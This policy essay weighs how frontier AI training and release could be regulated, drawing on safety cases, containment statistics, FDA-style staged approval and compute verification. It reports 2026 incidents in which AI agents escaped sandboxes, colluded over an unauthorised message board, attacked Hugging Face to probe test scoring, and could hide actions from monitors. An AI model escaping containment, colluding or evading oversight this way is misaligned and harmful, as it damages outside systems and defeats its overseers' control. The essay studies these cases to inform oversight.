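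Haddon-Cave traced the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. The people writing its safety case therefore treated it as paperwork. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who know the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has also criticized safety cases, because people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could be dangerous.

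Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) have some protection against mistaking a well-written safety case for a safe design, because they can compare the case with established engineering practice. If an operator proposes an unusual valve, they can ask why it departs from the code. An inspector of AI training infrastructure would have far less to compare a case with, and might end up judging how well the company writes.

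### OpenAI's plan for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for what a safety case should contain, along with a call for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The guidelines apply only to this stage of training, not to internal or external deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

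The training team would have to explain how it discourages bad behaviour during training, contains the model and monitors its actions. To test containment, it would let saved versions of the model from frontier runs attack the sandbox and the systems around it. It would also record the agents' actions in storage that nobody can later edit.

Someone outside the training team would then write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team would have to respond. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest description of the next steps. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if staff failed to acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. The company would also have to be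 ready to pause every related run if someone found a new weakness that undermined the case.

The dissent report addresses the problem that Haddon-Cave and Leveson identified, because one person's job is to argue that the run is unsafe. But that person and the leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI. A regulator could keep most of the procedure and give one of the vetoes to a public official.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* had already proposed something similar. Developers would first notify the government of a frontier run, later submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually need the regulator's approval. The paper assumed each company would start such a run only once or twice a year. Reinforcement learning now produces many more runs, so one case would probably have to cover a programme of them.

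In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger thezvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company followed all of them. But he doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of risks. He would count an agent's attempt to escape as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its risk management process.

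### Testing one claim

A safety case for a run with AI agents would probably include the claim that the agents stay inside their test environment. The parties first have to agree on what counts as leaving, because an agent might find a gap without using it, or reach another machine in the same cluster but not the internet. Suppose the regulator defines a breach as any contact with a system outside an approved list, and a trial as one agent working on one task from start to finish. It sets the limit at one breach in 10,000 trials.

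If the true breach rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 trials without a breach is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A developer that completes about 30,000 trials without a breach can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A test planned to allow one breach would need about 47,000 trials for the same confidence.

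Even under a limit of one breach in 10,000 trials, a large run gives a rare breach many chances to happen. If 1,200 independent agents each do one task and breach at exactly that rate, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰, or about 11 per cent. Over ten such runs, it is about 70 per cent. To keep the chance below 1 per cent for a single run, the regulator would need to set a limit of roughly one breach in 120,000 trials, and the developer would need about 360,000 trials without a breach to show that it met the limit.

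These figures also assume that the agents tested resemble those in the run, although training keeps changing the model. The assumption of independence can fail more badly.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

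OpenAI and two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked, not at stealing the answers. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

Communication between agents undermines the calculation. Suppose an escape requires two discoveries, and each agent has a 1-in-100 chance of making each one. An agent working alone makes both about once in 10,000 trials, which is the regulator's limit. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance of a breach is 11 per cent. If they can share what they find, about 12 of them will make each discovery, and the group needs only one of each. The chance of a breach then rises to more than 99.99 per cent, even though no agent has become more capable.

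The accident would probably also be larger. When independent agents breach at the permitted rate, usually only one gets out. Agents that share information can all use the same route, so one gap may release hundreds.

Tests of agents working alone would therefore be weak evidence about a run in which agents could communicate. The developer would have to treat each whole run as a single trial. Its 30,000 agents would make up only 25 runs of 1,200, and if all 25 were clean, it could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 11 per cent of runs would have a breach. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 full runs, all of them clean. A developer is unlikely to rehearse a large training run 300 times. Even if it did, a weakness in equipment shared by all the rehearsals would make the trials less independent.

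Without mature standards, an inspector would need other evidence. For example, the developer could show that its agents have no way to communicate, then have other agents try to prove it wrong. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents that should be off limits. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that these teams found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming its most advanced training on 1 October. Such tests find particular weaknesses but do not produce a breach rate that an inspector could compare with a limit.

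The developer could also argue that it would stop a breach before it caused serious harm. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. In the September escape, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

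The September result is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had already studied the July incident when it built the new system. But neither shows that monitoring would work against an agent trying to avoid it. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

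Multiplying the failure rates of the sandbox and the monitoring could understate the risk of an undetected escape, because an agent skilled enough to leave the sandbox may also be unusually good at avoiding the monitors. If the sandbox fails once in 100 runs and monitoring misses one escape in 100, multiplying gives one undetected escape in 10,000 runs, but the true rate could be much higher. An inspector could still accept a safety case built on separation, hostile testing and a fast response, but the decision would rest more on judgement than on a measured rate.

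### Rules that companies write for themselves

A regulator could avoid some of that judgement by asking whether a company did what it promised, since a company can't easily claim that its own rule was unworkable. Ball considers the developers' safety frameworks the best available starting point. California, New York and Illinois already require large developers to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

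Ball proposes that government-licensed private bodies check whether developers follow their frameworks and how they control the automation of their own research. He doubts that a government agency could offer the salaries, computing resources or flexibility that the best specialists expect. After a few years inside the companies, the private bodies might know enough to help write common standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is more cautious about private assessors. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments faster and more independently.

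The company still chooses the rules and can change them, even if someone else checks compliance. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged its safety rulebook was out of date and began rewriting it. The revision was sensible after the July incident, but if a regulator had been enforcing the rulebook, the company it was checking would have been rewriting the standard for passing. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) had already found that developers lacked a rigorous justification for the specific numbers in their thresholds.

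The European Commission faces a version of this problem. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena gives an example of a choice still left to the company. OpenAI disclosed in its report on GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably, but released the model anyway and relied mainly on having trained it to behave well. Lena thinks the decision may have been defensible, but under rules like these an official has little basis for saying it was not.

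David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued that rules alone would not fix the problem. He wants AI companies to have redundant safeguards like those in nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replies that it continues to strengthen its safety practices. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees with Robinson that a company determined to get around its rules will find a way, but still wants rules and laws as well as a better culture.

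Ball accepts that his auditors would at first only check whether companies follow their own frameworks, but he argues that nobody else can yet write better ones. This is a reasonable argument for starting with those frameworks, but a much weaker one for letting companies lower their own requirements later.

### Minimum standards on a short cycle

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would take away the companies' power to lower their requirements. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, developers would still write frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for them and review those standards on a fixed cycle. The frameworks would have to cover five areas:

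- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- hacking;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

For each area, a developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient and what result would make it act. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private bodies might later help check compliance, but ARI would never delegate the judgment of whether a framework is good enough. If the developer and the examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they resolved the dispute.

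The scheme lets the regulator begin with the best practice available and improve on it. If one developer shows that a stronger safeguard is feasible, the regulator can require it of everyone in the next cycle. The regulator could also relax technical rules as methods improved, provided the margin of safety did not shrink. However, officials would need to measure that margin to apply the condition, and few available tests can do that.

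Ball wrote in June that a government standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September. He also thought the government lacked the experts to write a good one. It had hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run its AI testing centre, but dismissed him within days. ARI does not say how long a cycle should be, but federal agencies often take more than a year to write a rule and consider public comments, so on Ball's estimate a standard could be out of date before it took effect.

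OpenAI's experience with one model supports his concern. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not captured, so it would have passed a standard made up of those tests. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, improved the safeguards and then restored limited access.

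Rules about procedures may last longer. Help Net Security reports that in August OpenAI set itself a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An inspector could check both limits from time-stamped records, and a regulator could shorten them as monitoring improved. However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the activity it covers.

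Ball's objection is therefore strongest against standards for how a model must perform in tests, and weaker against rules on records, alerts and who can stop a run, most of which would still make sense for next year's model. But a company could follow all of these rules and still start a run that is too dangerous, because they don't address which runs are too dangerous to start.

ARI proposes separate measures for dangers that arise between cycles. Developers would report quarterly on how far they had automated AI research, and report any major change within four business days. Senior officials could halt a dangerous activity immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This would allow a quick response to an obvious emergency, but it would do less to settle ordinary disputes about acceptable risk, because a court would require substantial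 evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Several proposals still leave the hardest detail to the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that one developer's plan for federal legislation says companies should be liable for severe harms but does not turn that principle into a workable standard. In December, OpenAI proposed shared limits that developers could pass only by showing adequate safeguards. According to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company did not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass it.

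### Waiting for the standards to mature

thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body for frontier AI in early 2027. Ball argues that people cannot discover good safety practice without experience of real use on a large scale. A rule written too early could make companies spend money on the wrong safeguards, or prevent the experience that would reveal the right ones. Semafor's columnist compares today's AI models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and technical progress.

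The comparison with aviation also supports regulating before standards are mature. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Commerce Department the job of certifying aircraft, licensing pilots and investigating accidents. Flying was still dangerous, and engineers had not yet settled many of the standards that aviation regulators use today. Those standards developed partly because officials had the power to examine aircraft and find out why they crashed.

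Learning from accidents also requires surviving them. The same columnist acknowledges that if AI could escape human control altogether, it would be the first technology that society could not safely learn to manage by trial and error. People who think that outcome very unlikely have more reason to wait. But less extreme accidents are already affecting outsiders. By late October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

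OpenAI itself now argues against waiting. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national safety requirements and prefers "meaningful action over policy perfection". OpenAI has an obvious interest in what those requirements contain.

A regulator that decided to wait could still collect the information it would later need. In September, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models and promised to disclose such incidents more systematically, even if they caused no harm. The company said the six cases did not show how often such behaviour occurred. A regulator would also need to know how many agents each developer had run, for how long and with what access, to calculate a failure rate from similar reports.

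## Arguments for and against approval before training or release

Fines, lawsuits and most inspections come after a company has acted, whereas prior approval requires the company to persuade an official first. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a doubtful training run then has to wait for permission instead of going ahead unless somebody stops it.

The argument for giving an AI regulator this power has four premises:

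1. Some training runs or releases could cause severe harm.
2. The harm may come before later enforcement can act.
3. A reviewer could tell acceptable plans from unacceptable ones.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost of delay and error.

Anyone who accepts all four premises for a particular step has good reason to want approval before it. Someone who rejects one of them may still favour inspections, incident reports or liability, none of which involves a veto. The premises can also hold for one step and fail for another, so a good argument for requiring approval before release may not justify requiring it before a training run.

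### 1. Some runs or releases could cause severe harm

Anderljung and colleagues list capabilities that would justify special regulation, including helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon, hacking on a catastrophic scale and evading human control. They count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model adds significantly to the risk. A model that repeats a recipe anyone can find in a library adds little. In 2023 they thought that no model in use was dangerous enough to justify such regulation and that licensing those models could burden developers excessively, so their case for licences depended on later models being more dangerous.

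One objection is that such harms are speculative. Lorica, for instance, thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) make a more careful version of this objection in *An FDA for AI?*, which compares AI regulation with that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They take no side on whether approval is desirable, but warn that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the strictest possible rule. A regulator would also have to consider how people would respond to the danger.

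Supporters can reply that a technology has never had to threaten human survival to require approval. Aviation regulators certify airliners to prevent accidents that kill a few hundred people. The attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's later warnings to other organisations, also made the harm less speculative, at least for hacking.

Those incidents happened during training and testing, so they strengthened the premise more for those stages than for release. They involved compromised computer systems, and they add little direct evidence to the case for approval based on the dangers of biological weapons or a permanent loss of control.

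### 2. The harm may come before later enforcement can act

Until 1938, an American company could sell most new medicines without showing anyone that they were safe. *Certified Safe* recounts how the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the remaining stock, but could seize it only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The following year, Congress required companies to provide evidence that new medicines were safe before selling them.

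Nobody can reliably retrieve copied model weights, whereas the FDA could collect bottles of a dangerous drug. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that someone will seize it and put it to another use, whereas a model is worth stealing even if its developer never releases it.

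Most laws impose consequences after something goes wrong instead of requiring approval beforehand. The threat of damages or a fine makes companies careful in advance, without requiring officials to predict what will go wrong. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also switch it off if it proves harmful. Libertarian critics of licensing therefore prefer liability and existing duties of care. Carpenter and Ezell reply that many industries have both approval and liability, so a good case for one does not rule out the other.

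Liability deters less when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, or when victims cannot show which model was responsible. It also depends on the company knowing what its systems are doing. OpenAI did not discover its agents' probable role in the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so a regulator relying on the company's report would have heard too late to stop it.

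The events of 2026 helped supporters of prior approval most on this point, although they also gave some support to monitoring as an alternative. If developers can detect and stop escapes as quickly as OpenAI's monitoring flagged the one in September, they may prevent some of the harm without prior approval. But a regulator relying on that monitoring would have to check it before the run began, which is a limited form of prior review. Monitoring also comes too late for weights that have already left the developer's facilities.

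### 3. A reviewer could tell acceptable plans from unacceptable ones

Drug regulators approve products whose effects nobody fully understands in advance. They do this by giving permission in stages. Each stage exposes more people to the drug and produces evidence for the next.

The company first tests the molecule in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, and may begin the trials after 30 days unless the agency objects. Phase I usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and looks mainly for toxic effects and a tolerable dose. In Phase II, the company gives the drug to up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase III involves hundreds or thousands of patients and tests whether the drug works and how often it causes harm. The company then submits all its results and manufacturing data to the FDA. A team of specialists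 there typically takes six to ten months to decide whether the company may sell the drug.

Even then, the FDA may not know about a drug's rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take the drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. The agency can therefore require further trials after approval, collect reports of side effects, change the label or withdraw the drug.

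Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing linked to a veto. A regulator that could only demand tests would have little power over a company that tested badly, but one with a veto can refuse to count a badly designed trial. Drug companies also have a reason to maintain a good relationship with the agency, because much of their future profit depends on drugs the agency has not yet approved. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

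The two authors then list what makes the system workable for drugs. The table compares those conditions with frontier AI.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | One molecule, with a legal definition | Developers and customers alter models and the software around them |
| Known companies | A sponsor answers for each drug | A few developers, but many companies that deploy their models |
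| Measurable harms | Doctors know many of the likely injuries and can count them | Some harms have no known probability, and people may not have imagined others |
| Visible tests | The regulator knows about the trials and sees their results | Developers test in private and keep uneven records |
| Few ways around the system | Insurers, doctors and police make unapproved drugs harder to sell | Large runs leave traces at data centres, but small or foreign ones are harder to find |

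Approval before training or release is best suited to cases where regulators deal with a few rich companies and very large training runs. Such companies can afford compliance staff, and an outsider may notice the chips and electricity they use. This argument was stronger in 2024, before small reinforcement-learning runs became such an important source of new capabilities.

Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of well-defined risks perhaps the most important obstacle to an approval system for AI. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. An AI regulator that learned of a dangerous failure in one version of a model might not know whether the next version would fail in the same way. Testers also tend to test for dangers they have already thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on the US mortgage companies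 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Another difference is that keeping a trial small offers less protection with an AI agent than with a drug. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, so if a Phase I drug turns out to be poisonous, dozens of people may suffer, but not thousands. A single AI agent with internet access can attack people who never agreed to take part. Early AI trials therefore have to limit what the model can reach as well as how many people use it.

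One reply is that drug regulators also began without good tests. A 1906 law let federal officials act against dangerous drugs only once they were on the market, although vaccines had faced something like prior approval since 1902. Congress added a safety review in 1938 and required proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology, statistics and clinical trial design improved. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that an AI regulator could likewise learn what it needs to know through registration and reporting rules. They admit that learning from experience is a poor plan if an early failure is a catastrophe that is hard to recover from.

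### A full approval scheme

*Certified Safe* addresses what a reviewer would examine. It describes a hypothetical new federal agency and follows one model through five phases, each ending with a decision by the agency.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 3×10^26 FLOP. It discusses the design informally with the agency and reports the planned compute. Because the run exceeds the scheme's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the agency appoints a board of officials and independent specialists. The developer then applies for authorisation to train. In its application, it describes the model and data, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of every site, and predicts how well the model will perform at several points during training.

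The predictions are the most original part of the scheme. The developer might forecast that the model will solve 30 to 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training. Training continues if the model solves 36 per cent, but if it solves 60 per cent, the developer has to revise its later forecasts and may have to improve its security, and the board can order a pause. The developer has a reason to forecast accurately, because it would pay for unnecessary precautions if its forecast were too high and risk an interruption if it were too low.

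While the model trained, the agency would write the requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. Some of the aviation requirements that the scheme imitates are precise, such as the rule that an airliner's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes. Officials would later repeat a sample of the developer's experiments, ideally without revealing in advance which ones. If the model passed, the agency would issue a "model deployment card" stating where and how the company could use it. Further tests, incident reports and inspections would follow, and the agency could suspend its approval.

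The weak point is the list of requirements, because regulators lack mature standards to base it on. *Certified Safe* says each requirement should be specific and the whole list should cover every serious risk, but it also says that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety. It suggests that early lists might rely more on general principles, but officials would then have to use their judgement again. The forecasts are also limited, because methods that predict average performance may miss a capability that appears suddenly.

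A reviewer can find a plan unacceptable without having to prove that a run is safe. The teams of AI models that OpenAI used to test its own defences found specific flaws, as did outside reviewers from METR and Redwood. An official with the same access could have refused to let training start until the company fixed them. The experience of 2026 therefore suggests that reviewers can recognise some bad plans for containing a model. It gives no evidence for the harder claim that they can recognise a good plan, or judge from a plan which capabilities a model will acquire.

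### 4. The benefit exceeds the cost of delay and error

A simple calculation shows what this premise depends on. Let p be the share of plans that would cause severe harm, s the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless plans that the reviewer wrongly refuses. H is the harm that a correct refusal prevents, C is the cost of refusing a harmless plan, and D is the average cost of delay per application. Approval is worthwhile if:

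p × s × H > (1 − p) × f × C + D

Suppose that 5 per cent of plans are dangerous and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of them but also refuses 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100 applications, the reviewer would correctly refuse four and wrongly refuse nine or ten, so about 70 per cent of the refusals would be mistakes. If each wrongful refusal costs $1 billion and delays cost an average of $50 million per application, review pays for itself when a dangerous plan would cause more than about $3.6 billion of harm. If only one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, that harm would have to exceed about $187 billion.

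These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the example shows why two people who agree about the quality of the reviewer can still disagree about approval, because they differ on how common dangerous plans are or how bad the worst ones would be. H should exclude any harm that liability, monitoring or inspection would prevent anyway.

The calculation leaves out the benefit of safer plans, which companies may prepare if they expect a review. A regulator could therefore do a great deal of good while refusing almost nothing. Its performance is hard to judge, because a regulator that approves everything out of laziness would have the same record.

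The most common objection is that review slows innovation. A slow review could use up much of the short period in which a frontier model earns back its cost, and it delays the model's benefits to its users. Anderljung and colleagues accept that compliance slows innovation, and add that badly designed rules could hold back safety research. They tentatively believe that the net effect on innovation could still be positive, because smaller companies could build products on an approved model with more confidence, and because a serious accident might provoke a backlash that slowed innovation much more. *Certified Safe* proposes saving time by having officials write the requirements while the model is training. Lorica calls short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

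Approval could also protect the largest developers from competition. They can afford lawyers and months of testing, while a new company may run out of money waiting for a decision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues, however, that compliance would be a small part of the already high cost of frontier training, and that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world. Other proposals include subsidies for small applicants and stronger action against companies that abuse a dominant position.

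The reply about cost works only while dangerous capabilities remain expensive. *Certified Safe* notes that by late 2023 Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, outperformed the best model of 2021, which was 40 times larger. Cheaper models will escape review unless regulators lower their threshold, which would bring in companies for which compliance is a heavy burden. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that its proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved sharply or developers could easily spread training across many sites. Regulators also have a conflict of interest, because their job is easier when only a few companies can build frontier models.

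Foreign competition raises two problems. Developers might move to a country with weaker rules, and rivals who never intended to comply might overtake those who do. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, wherever it was developed, because few companies would give up a large market. That could work for releases, but it would give a regulator no control over foreign training runs or foreign companies' internal use of their models.

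The history of drug regulation gives some reason to think that strict national standards can survive weaker ones abroad. Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe's standards were once weaker than those of the United States but became stricter over time, and did not drag American standards down. They expect international agreement to matter more for AI, however, because the harm from a model can spread so easily. Supporters also argue that security checks before training protect a country's lead by making models harder to steal. This is a good argument where rivals rely on theft, but it doesn't address rivals that train their own models.

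The fear of regulatory capture stems from a shortage of expertise. An agency that cannot judge a training plan itself will depend on advice from people who work for developers, used to work for them or hope to. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners at US agencies in 2022, and frontier AI has no comparable workforce. Anderljung and colleagues recommend rotating officials between roles, making them wait before they take industry jobs, and seeking advice from universities and public-interest groups. These measures make capture less likely but do not produce more experts. But a regulator without a veto would face the same pressure from industry, and companies would have even less reason to share information with it.

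Officials may also abuse the power to refuse approval. Anderljung and colleagues warn that narrow political interests or an authoritarian government could exploit it. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would help limit such abuse. The US government's informal control over releases in June 2026 had no published criteria, so it illustrates the risks of official discretion more than it tests the licensing proposals.

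The events of 2026 did not settle whether the benefits of requiring approval outweigh the drawbacks. OpenAI's pause in September shows that a developer can survive a short stop that it chooses. It provides little evidence about how a developer would fare if officials refused approval for months, or about how often officials would wrongly refuse a plan.

### Approval before training, internal use or release

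As a model moves towards release, the evidence about it improves, but fewer of the possible harms are still preventable.

| Approval point | Evidence available | Harm still preventable | Harm that may already have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The plan, site security, containment tests and forecasts from earlier models | Theft or escape during training, and everything later | Harm from earlier models used to prepare the run |
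| Before internal deployment | Tests of the model itself and records of incidents in training | Sabotage or escape through company systems, and unsafe use in building the next model | Theft or escape during training and testing |
| Before release | All of the above, experience from internal use, and tests of the finished product | Misuse by customers and the deliberate publication of dangerous weights | Theft, escape or damage during internal use |

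Regulators in other industries most commonly require a licence to sell, but such a licence would not prevent theft before release or cover internal use. Anderljung and colleagues add that some models may never go on sale, because a company can use them privately and sell what they produce.

They also give examples of regulators controlling development. An experimental aircraft in the United States needs its own certificate and must fly under special restrictions. Most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government, pass a security check and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything.

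A regulator could grant a development licence without judging how capable the model will be. As example requirements, Anderljung and colleagues suggest protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. A reviewer could check much of this before training starts. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 94 per cent agreed that developers of very advanced AI should assess the risks before training, and 98 per cent agreed that they should do so before deployment. But the survey question was about assessment by the developer, which someone could support while opposing a government veto.

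*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the government's role grow with the risks. The government would first require notification of large training runs, then risk assessments, and eventually approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Before release, companies would at first have to share their own test results, later undergo independent testing, and finally obtain authorisation.

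The advantage of this order is that officials would read many risk assessments before they had to refuse one. They could compare developers' predictions with what happened and check whether their own judgements had been sound. The disadvantage is that harm may occur while they are still learning.

Internal deployment is the hardest stage to regulate. *Certified Safe* lists it among the settings for which a company could seek approval, and proposes fewer bias tests if only trusted employees would use the model. But a model with access to the company's code and training systems can do kinds of damage that a customer's chatbot cannot, so approval for internal use might need stricter containment tests than approval for release.

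Some proposals would require developers to release a model publicly before using it in their own research. The version Lorica describes sets a period of three to nine months. This would delay the use of new models to build their successors and give outsiders time to find faults. Lorica doubts that public use would reveal what happens when a model has access to a developer's research tools. The requirement would also expose the public to misuse before the developer had learned much from its own staff's use of the model.

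A regulator could combine the approval points by following the model of drug trials and deciding at each point how much access the evidence justifies. Before Phase I, the FDA asks whether the early evidence and the limits on the trial make it reasonable to continue, and does not require proof that the drug is safe. An AI regulator could similarly approve a training run because the weights are secure and the agents are contained, without claiming to know what the model will be able to do. It could then approve specific internal uses based on tests of the model, and release based on those tests and the record of internal use.

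Staged approval relies on companies keeping to the limits between stages, and drug companies have not always met such conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Regulators can notice an unapproved AI release because customers can see it, but they would need a whistleblower or access to the company's records to discover that a developer has given an unapproved model to its own engineers.

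## What an inspector can measure at a training cluster

To tell whether a company has stayed within its approval, an inspector has to establish that the training run took place as described and that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats these as separate problems, because a company can describe one run accurately and leave out another. The company might also have chips at a site the inspector does not know about.

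Much of the research on this subject concerns treaties between rival states, so it assumes an operator with a government's resources and a strong motive to deceive. A domestic regulator that can fine a company and question its staff may be able to accept weaker evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Usable in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Which chips are on the site | Yes, by visiting; a shared register of owners is a proposal |
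| Network layout | Which chips can work together, and what connects them to the outside | Yes, with the operator's help |
| Power draw | How hard the site is working | Yes for the whole site; probes on single chips are prototypes |
| Job-scheduler records | Which job had which chips, and for how long | Yes, if the records are honest |
| Stored checkpoints | Whether the declared training leads to the declared model | Research only |
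| Signed chip reports | What a particular chip measured about its own work | Some parts exist; secure meters are research |

### Chips, cables and electricity

AI chips have serial numbers, often burned into the chip by the manufacturer, which an inspector can read by eye or electronically. To find missing chips, she would choose serial numbers at random from the operator's list and look for those chips on the floor. She would then choose machines at random on the floor and check their chips' serial numbers against the list to find any that were not declared.

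*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as usable now and a register of chips and their owners as a near-term possibility. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make advanced chips in 2023, so officials could count the chips where they are made. Officials could also check a chip's location by having a server at a known location send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server. One estimate is that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, O'Gara and colleagues question how it could work at a data centre that cuts its chips off from the internet for security.

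An inventory does not show what the chips are doing. The network layout shows which of them could work together on one large training run. An inspector can follow some cables and compare them with the approved map, but at a cluster of 100,000 chips she would also need the operator's management software, which can display the configuration in detail. O'Gara and colleagues consider using this software the easiest method when the operator cooperates, but doubt that it would be secure against a dishonest one. No single device can confirm the whole map, because a server has information only about its own connections and a switch only about its neighbours. Engineers also keep replacing failed parts, so the map changes often even when the operator is honest.

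The boundary of the site is simpler to watch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and record the time and a hash of all traffic. A hash is a short code computed from data that lets someone confirm later that the data is the same, without the device having to store the data itself. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. An ordinary connection log would be cruder, but it could reveal an agent contacting a destination outside the approved list.

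Electricity meters already measure a whole site's consumption. Large training runs draw high power for weeks, but so do climate simulations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, found no study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training.

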